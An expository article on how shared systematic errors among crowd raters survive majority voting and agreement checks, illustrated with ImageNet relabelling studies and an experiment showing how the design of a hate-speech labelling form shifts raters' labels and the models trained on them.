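# Evidence of shared systematic errors among crowd raters

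## What a shared rater error is and why voting does not remove it

A shared systematic error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item because of a common cause. Raters are people who label items for pay or by invitation, for example by marking a photograph as showing a dog, a comment as toxic, or one chatbot answer as better than another. Developers train machine-learning systems on these labels and treat them as the correct answers when testing the systems, so an error that most raters share can enter a dataset as correct.

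*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea behind this practice to the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 described how a crowd at an auction had accurately guessed the weight of an ox. Online marketplaces for small tasks later made crowds easy to hire. About 25,000 workers on one of them, Amazon Mechanical Turk, supplied the roughly 14 million labels in ImageNet, an image collection that drove major advances in computer vision. Averaging the guesses about the ox worked because some were too high and others too low. If everyone had first seen the same wrong weight on a card, their guesses would have been off in the same direction, and averaging would not have removed the error.

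### From several answers to one label

Raters sometimes misread items, get tired, or click the wrong button. Dataset builders therefore give each item to several raters and combine their answers. The simplest way is a majority vote, which picks the label most raters gave. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this method implicitly treats raters as equally reliable and statistically independent.

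Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped the assumption of equal reliability. They studied the case where several doctors take a history from the same patient and record different answers, and nobody knows the true one. The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer for every possible true label. Since both the tables and the true labels are unknown, the method estimates them together. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then computes each rater's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to compute how probable each label is for each item, and repeats these two steps with the updated labels until the estimates converge.

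*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which a model's answer differs from the majority vote. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two raters answer 1 and a third answers 2. The first two also answer 1 for 40% and 30% of the items that truly belong to category 2, while the third answers 2 for only 10% of the items that truly belong to category 1. Multiplying each category's base rate by the probabilities of the three raters' answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. When these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of category 1 is only 0.11.

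That multiplication is legitimate only under conditional independence: once an item's true label is fixed, one rater's answer carries no information about another's. With t for the true label and r₁ to r_M for the answers of M raters, the assumption is

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_M | t) = P(r₁ | t) × P(r₂ | t) × … × P(r_M | t)

The left side is the probability of the whole pattern of answers, given the true label. The right side calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of each rater's answer, given that label. If three raters each err on 10% of items, the formula gives a one in a thousand chance that all three err on the same item. If all three err on the same 10% because those items are misleading, the actual chance is one in ten.

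Raters who work separately can still make errors that are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent because no voter influenced another. People who never meet may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noise, and each of these can push their answers the same way. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which covers labels from both language models and people, stresses that high accuracy in each source of labels does not guarantee that the remaining errors are independent.

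### Two worlds with the same average accuracy

Suppose a task has two possible labels and raters are right 70% of the time on average.

In world A, every rater has a 70% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others. World B has two kinds of items, and nobody has marked which is which. Each rater is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where something misleads everybody. Mean accuracy is again 70% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%).

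| Raters per item | Majority right in world A | Majority right in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | just under 75% |
| 25 | 98.3% | just under 75% |

For five raters in world A, the chances that exactly three, four or all five are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Adding more raters brings this figure towards 100%. In world B, a majority of five is right on 99.1% of the ordinary items and 0.9% of the misleading ones, a weighted average of 74.6%. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading quarter of items, where a single rater has a 10% chance of being right. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) makes the same general point, that aggregation easily resolves random and independent mistakes but can amplify a bias that raters share.

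In world B, raters' answers are not conditionally independent, because the kind of item is hidden. If one rater is right about an item, a second has an 87% chance of being right, but if the first is wrong, that chance falls to 30%. In world A it is 70% either way. Conditioning on the kind of item as well as its true label would restore independence, but the raters are right less than half the time on one of the two kinds, so a large majority can't be relied on to be right there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standing tension between independence and competence, two premises that the optimistic theorems about majority voting need together.

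The best known of those theorems is Condorcet's, from 1785, which applies to world A. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. A later version, which applies to world B, allows for circumstances that mislead everyone, as long as they are less common than circumstances that help voters to the same degree. Larger groups are still more accurate under this version, but their accuracy approaches only the probability that circumstances are favourable, which is 75% in world B.

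*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit in terms of wrong majorities. As the panel grows, the share of majorities that are wrong approaches the share of cases in which a shared factor has pulled accuracy below one half. The paper also shows how little the extra raters add. If γ is the correlation between two raters' correctness, the vote share of n raters varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent raters. In world B, γ is about 0.57, so five raters are equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.75.

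Voting fails where a common cause makes the wrong answer more popular than the right one, and correlated errors alone do not guarantee this. Suppose raters were right 75% of the time on three quarters of the items and 55% of the time on the rest. The mean is again 70%, and their errors are still correlated because some items are harder for everyone. But the typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, so a majority vote among enough raters would almost always be right.

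Dataset builders rarely know the true labels, so they commonly judge quality by inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same label. In world A, two raters agree when both are right (49% of items) or both are wrong (9%), 58% in all. In world B, they agree on 82% of items of either kind, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the worse labels look more reliable. Correcting for chance does not fix this. The correction subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement is 1. With two equally common labels, world A scores 0.16 and world B scores 0.64. Keeping only the items on which all five raters agree widens the gap in accuracy, with 98.6% of the remaining labels right in world A and 75% in world B.

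Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. When one label dominates the data, even accurate raters can score low after the correction for chance, and two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. They cite a collection of texts in which raters marking names tended to miss the same hard ones, which inflated their agreement. Agreement can therefore come from a correct label or a common bias, and *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labelling by people and language models together, allows for both explanations while it gathers further judgements.

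The Dawid–Skene model does not remove shared errors. It can correct for a rater who is unusually lenient or careless by comparing that rater with the others, but the comparison doesn't help when nearly everyone makes the same error. Votes alone cannot distinguish world B from a world in which raters are right 90% of the time on every item.

### Five common causes

World B does not specify what misleads the raters. In the documented cases, the cause is usually the instructions, the design of the form, examples or suggestions that raters saw beforehand, shortcuts in judging, or a shared background.

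Instructions can cause shared errors by being wrong, but more often they are incomplete. Pradhan and colleagues give the example of the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which leaves open whether to count wolves, wax sculptures and dogs that are only partly in view. A requester who wants data for a self-driving car needs different answers from one who runs a toy shop. If most raters fill the gap in the same way, the majority vote will reflect their interpretation, which may not be the requester's. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, attributes most violations of conditional independence among human raters to vague coding rules. In his example, researchers want a speech in the US Congress to count as pro-immigration if any part of it values immigrants or favours looser policies, but raters apply the label only to speeches that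 do both, so they mislabel speeches that do only one.

The rating form affects raters' answers separately from the text of the instructions. It sets the question, the order of the items and the available options, so no rater can choose an option it omits. Examples and suggestions influence raters through anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to shift towards an answer seen beforehand. A suggested label can lead many raters to the same wrong answer even if their answers would have varied without it.

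Shortcuts are rules of thumb that raters use instead of making the judgement they were asked for. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters may give too much weight to words the two sentences share. Shared background includes language, culture, politics and expertise, and it matters most when the pool of raters is narrow. A panel of novices may misread a specialist text in the same way, and another novice would probably do no better.

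These causes overlap in practice. When an instruction is vague, raters can fall back on their background or on shortcuts to choose an answer, so a dataset builder may have trouble tracing a shared error to a single cause.

### When a label is wrong and when raters merely differ

World B assumes that every item has a correct label. This assumption is mostly safe for photographs of dogs but much less safe for toxicity (roughly, how rude or abusive a comment is), because people can reasonably disagree about the same words.

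What counts as a rater error depends on what the task asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive tasks, which ask raters for their own view, from prescriptive tasks, which ask them to apply one stated rule. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. Raters asked whether they personally found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, while those asked to apply detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, so the rise came from the detail of the guidelines. That rise is useful if the aim is to apply one policy, but it is a gain in consistency, not necessarily in accuracy. Because all 20 raters used the same guidelines, a flaw in them would affect the whole group.

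It is reasonable to call a label on a subjective item an error if it doesn't follow the stated task, if it varies with a feature irrelevant to the task, or if raters change it when they get relevant context.

It is easiest to check whether raters have departed from the task when there is a written rule. If the rule defines threats as toxic and raters label a clear threat non-toxic, they have misapplied the rule, however many of them agree. This check is of little use in a descriptive task, which asks raters for their sincere views, although a rater can still misread the post.

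The check for irrelevant features compares items that match in everything relevant to the task. If a form asks only whether a comment insults its reader, and raters score the same comment as more insulting when it contains spelling mistakes, the spelling has influenced the label. Nakamura's formal requirement is that, given the true label, nothing else in the text may affect the rater's answer. The check can reveal an error even when the correct label for either comment is unknown, because the two ratings should have matched.

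Having raters reconsider their labels comes closest to asking them which ones were errors. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labeled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same raters judged all 1,933 pairs of label and reason, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it. By that standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one error, and many items still had more than one valid label after the errors were removed.

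In one borderline item from the study, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater labelled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, though two of the other three raters found the original reason sound. The label is an error under the study's rule, but a rule based on the other raters' judgement would have kept it.

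Reconsideration also works poorly where shared errors are strongest. A rater who still holds the mistaken assumption will confirm the label, and has no prompt to change it if nobody wrote down the better reading. When Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data, the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, yet raters were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. This is consistent with legitimate variation in how people read the sentences, but also with a settled misreading.

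Some critics would object to the whole exercise on the grounds that an "error" in a toxicity label is often only a departure from the values of the majority, or of whoever wrote the form. The objection has force. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that choosing one belief for a dataset risks disregarding minority views if the people concerned have no part in the choice. Suppose a rule calls every slur toxic, and raters from a community that uses one of those slurs among friends label such posts harmless. They have departed from the task, but they will stand by their labels on a second look. They based those labels on who is speaking to whom, which they have good reason to think is relevant.

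The checks can show that these raters did not follow the rule, but not that the rule is a good one or that its author was right to leave the speaker out. Those are questions about what the label is for. The checks do require a standard that exists before the vote. If the majority's answer is itself the standard, the majority cannot be wrong, so a shared error is impossible by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the same requirement for jury theorems, and adds that the standard need not be an objective moral fact and could be a norm that a society has already worked out.

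The opposite mistake is to treat every stable pattern among raters as a legitimate perspective, which Chew and colleagues caution against. Two raters who regularly agree may share a view of the world, but they may also share a shortcut, a set of guidelines or the same training examples, and the pattern of agreement looks the same in each case.

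## ImageNet: raters asked to confirm one label at a time

ImageNet-1k, the part of ImageNet that researchers use most, covers 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes. It has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). The test labels are not public, so developers usually compare their models on the validation set, which has 50 images per class. Each image has one official label, and under the standard measure a model gets credit only if its top guess matches that label. Roughly one official label in nine is wrong by the latest count, and many of the errors stem from the form that the original raters filled in.

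### From search query to label

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators collected images. They chose classes from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms under a definition and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For each class, they queried several search engines with its synonyms and with words from the class above it, so the search for "whippet" also included "whippet dog". They ran some queries in other languages to find more images. Each image's proposed label was the class whose query had returned it, and the only remaining decision was whether to keep the image.

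Raters on Mechanical Turk decided whether candidate images matched a label, using a form that showed the name and description of one class, links to Wikipedia and a grid of images. Their instructions were to select every image that contained an object of that class, even if the image was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Several raters saw each grid, and ImageNet's creators kept an image if a "convincing majority" had selected it, with a threshold that varied by class. The form did not show the other 999 classes or give raters a way to propose a better label.

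Tsipras and colleagues say that asking raters to confirm one label at a time is somewhat leading. A rater shown a terrier with the name of one breed may not know that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and so may not know how closely to look. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a school bus officially labeled "passenger car" and a feather boa labeled "quill". Each label seems plausible until the better one appears next to it.

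When a search engine returns the wrong thing, it often returns something similar, which raters tend to accept, so the check is weakest on the errors the dataset most needed it to catch. Adding raters does not help, because they all see the same name and lack the same alternatives. Showing raters a written definition did not always prevent the error either. The form gave WordNet's definition of "sunglass", a convex lens for starting fires, but Kisel and colleagues found that the class still ended up representing sunglasses, which already had a class of their own.

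### The same images under two questions

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much the form of the question mattered, using 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. To find plausible alternative labels, they ran ten image classifiers (models that assign a class to an image), ranging from weak to strong. The classifiers' top five predictions, together with the official label, gave about 14 distinct labels per image.

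They then tested all of these labels using a copy of the original form. Raters saw grids of 48 images under a single class name, and nine raters judged each grid. A label's selection frequency is the share of raters who select the image under that name. Raters selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Some of these extra labels were correct because the image contained several objects, but raters often accepted many labels, sometimes as many as ten, for images in which they saw only one object.

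For the second form, the team kept the strongest candidate labels for each image, typically fewer than five, and showed them together to new raters. These raters chose one label for every object that the list covered and identified the main object. The team used this form on the 6,761 images where an alternative to the official label was still plausible.

The number of labels that at least two raters chose for the main object fell substantially, partly because each rater could name only one. Nine raters with one choice each can give at most four labels two or more votes, whereas on separate grids each rater could accept any number of names for an image. A comparison with the official labels is more informative. When raters saw one name at a time, another label tied with or beat the official one on nearly 40% of images. When they saw the candidates together, their choice of main label differed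 from the official one on only about 20%. The two figures are not fully comparable because the first counts ties, but they suggest that raters could often tell the labels apart once they saw them side by side.

Untrained workers rated the same images under both forms, but the question differed, so the form must have caused at least part of the confusion. If raters had been unable to tell the classes apart, seeing the names together would have helped them little. The comparison is less clean than experiments in which other researchers randomised the form for text labels, because the second group saw only labels that the first group had favoured.

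The second form also showed that more than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most raters named a main object other than the official one. An image might be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although raters thought the military uniform was the main object. The original raters had made no mistake, because their form asked only whether the image contained a pickelhaube. A better yes-or-no check would not have solved this problem, which comes from treating their "yes" as the one correct answer to the question of what the image shows.

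Classifiers can learn these quirks. In the 650 images, they predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Beyer and colleagues found the same with images of desktop computers, most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the stronger models matched it 71% of the time.

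### Laptop or notebook

The classes "laptop, laptop computer" and "notebook, notebook computer" show how an error can pass through every stage. WordNet defines the first as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and the second as "a small compact portable computer". Kisel and colleagues point out that the first definition is a special case of the second and that people now use the two words interchangeably. A search for either word is therefore likely to return the same kinds of computer.

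Careful raters who are shown portable computers under the name "notebook computer" will select them, as will those shown similar images under "laptop computer". Tsipras and colleagues found that the Wikipedia links for the two classes overlapped, so looking up the terms would not have helped much. After a majority has approved both sets of images, the official label indicates little more than which search query found the picture.

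Such labels give models almost nothing to learn from. Tsipras and colleagues found that even the best classifiers scored below 40% on some of the pairs of classes that raters confused. No classifier did much better than chance at telling the two classes in these pairs apart, and accuracy on them had largely stopped improving while overall accuracy rose.

Kisel and colleagues checked the "laptop" and "notebook" classes with OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. It classified 35.8% of the training images officially labelled "laptop" as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. Of the images officially labelled "notebook", it classified 65.8% as notebooks and 17.2% as laptops. Excluding predictions of other classes, it matched the official label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model could raise its score on this pair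 by learning subtle differences between the two sets of search results without getting better at recognising computers.

Raters saw the word "maillot" in two ImageNet labels with different meanings. WordNet uses "maillot" for dancers' tights and "maillot, tank suit" for a one-piece bathing suit.

### Noise in selection frequencies

Selection frequency is estimated from a small number of raters, which can bias comparisons between images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in ImageNet-v2, a test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by repeating the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original, even though Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, using about ten raters per image.

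Engstrom and colleagues explain the bias with two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads every time and look like they belong in the first pile. Another ten flips would show that they are fair. Similarly, the candidates for ImageNet-v2 came from a pool of images that raters had not yet filtered, so a high reading for a candidate was more likely to be due to luck than a high reading for an original ImageNet image.

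A simplified model in the paper shows how the bias depends on the number of raters. If n raters judge each candidate, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new dataset has the intended spread of selection frequencies, and the rest has the spread of the unfiltered pool. α and β describe the shape of that pool's distribution. If both are 2, the share that resembles the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten raters and 9% with 40.

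The team then showed images from both datasets to 40 raters each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. In the earlier measurements, ImageNet-v2 had been slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. After the team corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The same bias could have inflated Tsipras and colleagues' figure of nearly 40%. The official labels had already passed one round of raters, so a low reading in a second round was more likely to be an underestimate. The team repeated the analysis with five raters per image instead of nine, which should have made the bias worse, but the results hardly changed. The bias does not affect the forced choice between candidates, because that test does not use these readings.

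Unlike the confusion between laptops and notebooks, this bias starts as random noise, so more raters reduce it.

### Relabelling with the alternatives in view

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set using a form that showed several candidate labels at once. They called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". To propose candidates, they chose six of 19 classifiers whose proposals together covered nearly all the labels that five computer-vision experts had accepted on a sample of 256 images. If all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without asking raters. That left 24,889 images for raters to check.

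Five raters judged each image against up to eight candidate labels, answering yes, no or maybe for each one. The team combined their answers with the Dawid–Skene model, which did better than a majority vote when the team checked both against the experts. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images without any. In a follow-up study of models' apparent mistakes, Beyer and colleagues concluded that the new labels had removed more than half of the labelling mistakes in the original set. The improvement did not extend to closely related classes, such as similar animals, which raters often could not tell apart even when shown examples.

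Other teams used people with more expertise. In a 2020 study, Shankar and colleagues had expert raters review every prediction that 72 models made on 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, according to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024). *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) also used experts, and merged classes that overlapped or contained one another. Peychev and colleagues report that its panel reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models and found that in 298 cases the model's answer was correct, the image was ambiguous, or the official label had a problem.

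### When classifiers supply the candidates

All of these studies used classifiers to propose alternative labels, and most of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Their proposals may have been unusually tempting to raters, which would make the original form look worse than it was. The figure of nearly 40% is therefore better read as a measure of how readily raters accept a plausible alternative than as the share of wrong labels. Classifiers' near misses are a reasonable test of this because search engines also tend to return near misses.

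Classifiers can also fail to propose the right label. Beyer and colleagues report that their six models found 97.1% of the correct labels, but the experts who decided which labels were correct had worked from the proposals of the full set of 19 models. The figure therefore shows how little was lost by going from 19 models to six, and doesn't account for correct labels that all 19 missed. The relabelling also skipped about half of the images because the models agreed with the official label, so an error that all of them had learned from the dataset would have remained. These gaps would mostly hide errors, so they cannot explain why the relabellings found so many.

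The best answer to the objection comes from an audit that used no classifiers. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 classes of wild animals. The experts answered nearly the same question as the original raters, which was whether the label matched the animal in the image. They found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In five classes, at least 90% of the labels were wrong.

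The worst class was "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal species. Only two of its 50 images were correct, and nearly all the others showed domestic ferrets indoors. An expert who relabeled the class for Kisel and colleagues found only one correct image. Luccioni and Rolnick suspect that photographers and raters, both non-experts, made the same mistake. In their account, the photographers' inaccurate descriptions misled the search engine, and the raters then approved the results.

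These results limit how much of the problem the form can explain. Experts could answer a question about a single label because they already knew the alternatives, which the original raters did not know and the form did not list. Showing both names helps a rater who can see the difference between a school bus and a passenger car, but does little for one who cannot tell a polecat from a ferret. Luccioni and Rolnick think inexperience was probably the biggest cause of the errors they found.

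In the study by Tsipras and colleagues, expertise could even have caused a rater's work to be discarded. Each grid contained at least five control images that officially belonged to the named class, and the researchers discarded a rater's work on a grid if the rater selected fewer than 40% of them. A ferret specialist who rejected the domestic ferrets would almost certainly have failed this check.

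### The latest counts

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe ReImageNet, the most complete relabelling so far, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven raters in-house and gave them related classes in groups. Before labelling anything, the raters studied the images in each class and wrote down a working definition. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and could give it any of the 1,000 labels. The raters saw suggestions from classifiers but could ignore them.

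About 12% of the official labels were wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 2,763 show a single ImageNet class other than the official one, 1,387 show several classes but not the official one, and 1,886 (3.8% of the validation set) show none of the 1,000 classes.

A third of the images (33.3%) had more than one valid label. Volkov and colleagues give lower rates for earlier work: 14.9% for ReaL, 18.3% for Shankar and colleagues, and 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier partial relabelling by the same group, reported a rate of roughly 40% for 625 classes. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked raters to label every visible object, but found that the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to cover only what a viewer notices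 immediately.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two full relabellings, ReImageNet and ReaL. Excluding uncertain images, 11.1% of the official labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The 15.7% figure matches the numbers published by Beyer and colleagues only if the 3,163 images without a ReaL label count as errors. It may therefore be too high, since raters can fail to settle on a label even when the official one is right.

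For 86% of images, the two relabellings agree on whether the official label is right. The label is therefore wrong according to both for only about 6% of images, and according to at least one for about 20%. So the overall error rate is better established than whether many individual labels are right. Kisel and colleagues had found a similar problem in older corrections, where only 33% of validation images had the same label in every study that had reviewed them.

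Wrong labels are more common among images selected for difficulty. Guo found 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those that could be judged using ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong official label. Developers of new benchmarks often keep the images that current models fail on, which can raise the proportion of wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, a test set built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

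ReImageNet could contain shared errors of its own. Its raters worked from one table of definitions, so a mistake in a class's definition would affect every image of that class. The raters all have a European background, none is an expert on the finer distinctions between species, and the suggestions on screen may have influenced them. The group also compared some of its labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on difficult images where the two disagreed. In about half of these cases, the raters either admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own.

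Volkov and colleagues have released the new labels and are still checking them, though they expect only minor changes. They note that most researchers continue to use the original 2012 labels.

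## Hate-speech forms and written instructions that shift every rater

All of ImageNet's raters used the same form, so later researchers had to rebuild it to find out how it had affected the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a form more directly by randomly assigning raters to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hateful or offensive. They use "annotation sensitivity" to mean the effect of data-collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

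They had good reason to expect an effect, because survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions change people's answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Such changes affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and labelling hate speech is closer to a matter of opinion than most labelling tasks.

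### Five versions of one form

The team took 3,000 tweets from a collection of about 25,000 that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. They used the collection's original labels only to select tweets with different levels of disagreement, so the sample does not represent Twitter as a whole. They recruited 917 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants.

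Every rater read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but does not meet the requirements for hate speech. According to the tutorial, a tweet could contain both.

Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets, and three raters labelled each tweet under each version. Two raters' work was corrupted and lost, leaving 44,900 pairs of answers, each with one answer about hate speech and one about offensive language.

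| Version | What the rater did | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answered on one screen per tweet, choosing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Answered on two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Answered on two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Went through all the tweets for hate speech, then through the same tweets for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
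| E | Went through all the tweets for offensive language, then through the same tweets for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have picked one option that seemed good enough and moved on without considering the other. The order of the options may also have mattered, since hate speech came first. Or seeing the two options together may have made raters exaggerate the difference between them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the team regretted not including a sixth version with the options in reverse order.

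The tutorial may also have contributed. Its definition of offensive language excludes hate speech, but one of its examples is a tweet that contains both. A rater who saw the two options side by side could reasonably have treated them as alternatives.

Raters also labelled more tweets hateful when the hate-speech question came first. The share was higher in B than in C, and higher in D than in E. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), where raters labelled 46.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The effect of a single screen was less consistent. In the earlier experiment, one screen produced more offensive labels than two (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8%), but in the later one it produced fewer. Dataset builders therefore cannot apply a standard correction for single-screen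 forms.

Some differences in the table are more secure than others. Kern and colleagues report that the 1.4-point gap in hateful labels between B and C is statistically significant, but it would be only about two standard errors if every label were independent. The 7.4-point gap in offensive labels between A and E and the 6.7-point gap in hateful labels between A and D are much harder to attribute to chance.

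### Why at least one version must be wrong

Random assignment makes the five groups of raters alike on average, and every group saw the same tweets and definitions. Any difference in the shares must therefore come from the form or from chance.

Suppose the tutorial's definition gives every tweet a correct answer, and let T be the percentage of the 3,000 tweets that are truly offensive. The error in version A's share is 51.6 − T, and the error in version E's share is 59.0 − T. Subtracting one from the other removes T:

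(59.0 − T) − (51.6 − T) = 7.4

The two errors differ by 7.4 points whatever T is, so at least one of them must be 3.7 points or more in size. By the same reasoning, the error for hateful labels must be at least 3.3 points in size in either version A or version D.

The subtraction does not show which version is wrong. If T is 60, version E's share was nearly right and raters using version A missed many offensive tweets, but if T is 50, A's share was nearly right and raters using E labelled too many tweets offensive. Even if a version's share matched T, its raters could have labelled many tweets wrongly, since missed tweets and false alarms can cancel out.

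The experiment also does not show that every rater shifted. The 7.4-point gap could come from a slight effect on everyone or a strong effect on some raters. In either case, adding more raters to one version does not remove the error. Suppose each rater has a 45% chance of calling a borderline tweet offensive under one version and a 55% chance under another. With three raters, the chance that a majority calls it offensive is 43% under the first version and 57% under the second. With 25 raters, the chances are about 31% and 69%, and with 101 raters, about 16% and 84%. Larger panels make each version's labels more stable, but the labels from the two versions differ more often.

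The comparison also misses any error that all five versions share. One of the tutorial's examples is a tweet that objects to a sports team's racist name. Raters were to label it offensive because it repeats the name. If that is a bad rule, it affected all five groups and would not show up in the differences between them. Neither would a shared bias against African American English, which researchers have documented in labels for this collection of tweets.

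Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. If each tweet has one true label, the effects of the form are label noise. If the labels from different versions of the form are equally valid, changing the form changes the concept being measured. "Noise" could mislead here because it suggests errors that average out, and these do not average out among raters who use the same version.

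### From the form to the model

To see whether the differences carried over to models, the team trained separate classifiers on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750, comparing its predictions with the labels from every version. They kept all three raters' labels instead of taking a majority vote, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

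On the combined test labels, BERT's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) varied with the version it had learned from. It ranged from 77.2% (version A) to 80.2% for offensive language, and from 68.1% (version C) to 70.4% for hate speech.

Models did not do best on labels from the version of the form they had learned from. The version used to collect the test labels often mattered more. Models of offensive language scored below average against version A's labels, while models of hate speech scored highest against them. A developer who used only one version could therefore get a better or worse score for the same model because of the form's layout.

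The form's influence shows more clearly in the models' predictions than in their accuracy. The offensive-language models for versions B to E agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.86 to 0.90, but with the version A model at only 0.68 to 0.75. The version A model had therefore learned a noticeably different definition of offensive language. The raters' majority labels also differed between versions, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These lower values are harder to interpret because they also reflect ordinary disagreement between panels of three raters, and no version had a second panel for comparison.

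The LSTM results are less clear, partly because the published table seems to contain a misprint. Its balanced-accuracy columns repeat BERT's figures for a different measure. In the remaining columns, version C is again the worst for learning hate speech, but version D, not A, is the worst for offensive language.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reused the same ratings to compare people with language models. Across the five versions of the form given to people, the standard deviation of the estimated share of tweets was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, while the standard error from sampling 3,000 tweets is about 0.9 points. Collecting more tweets would reduce the sampling error but not the differences between forms.

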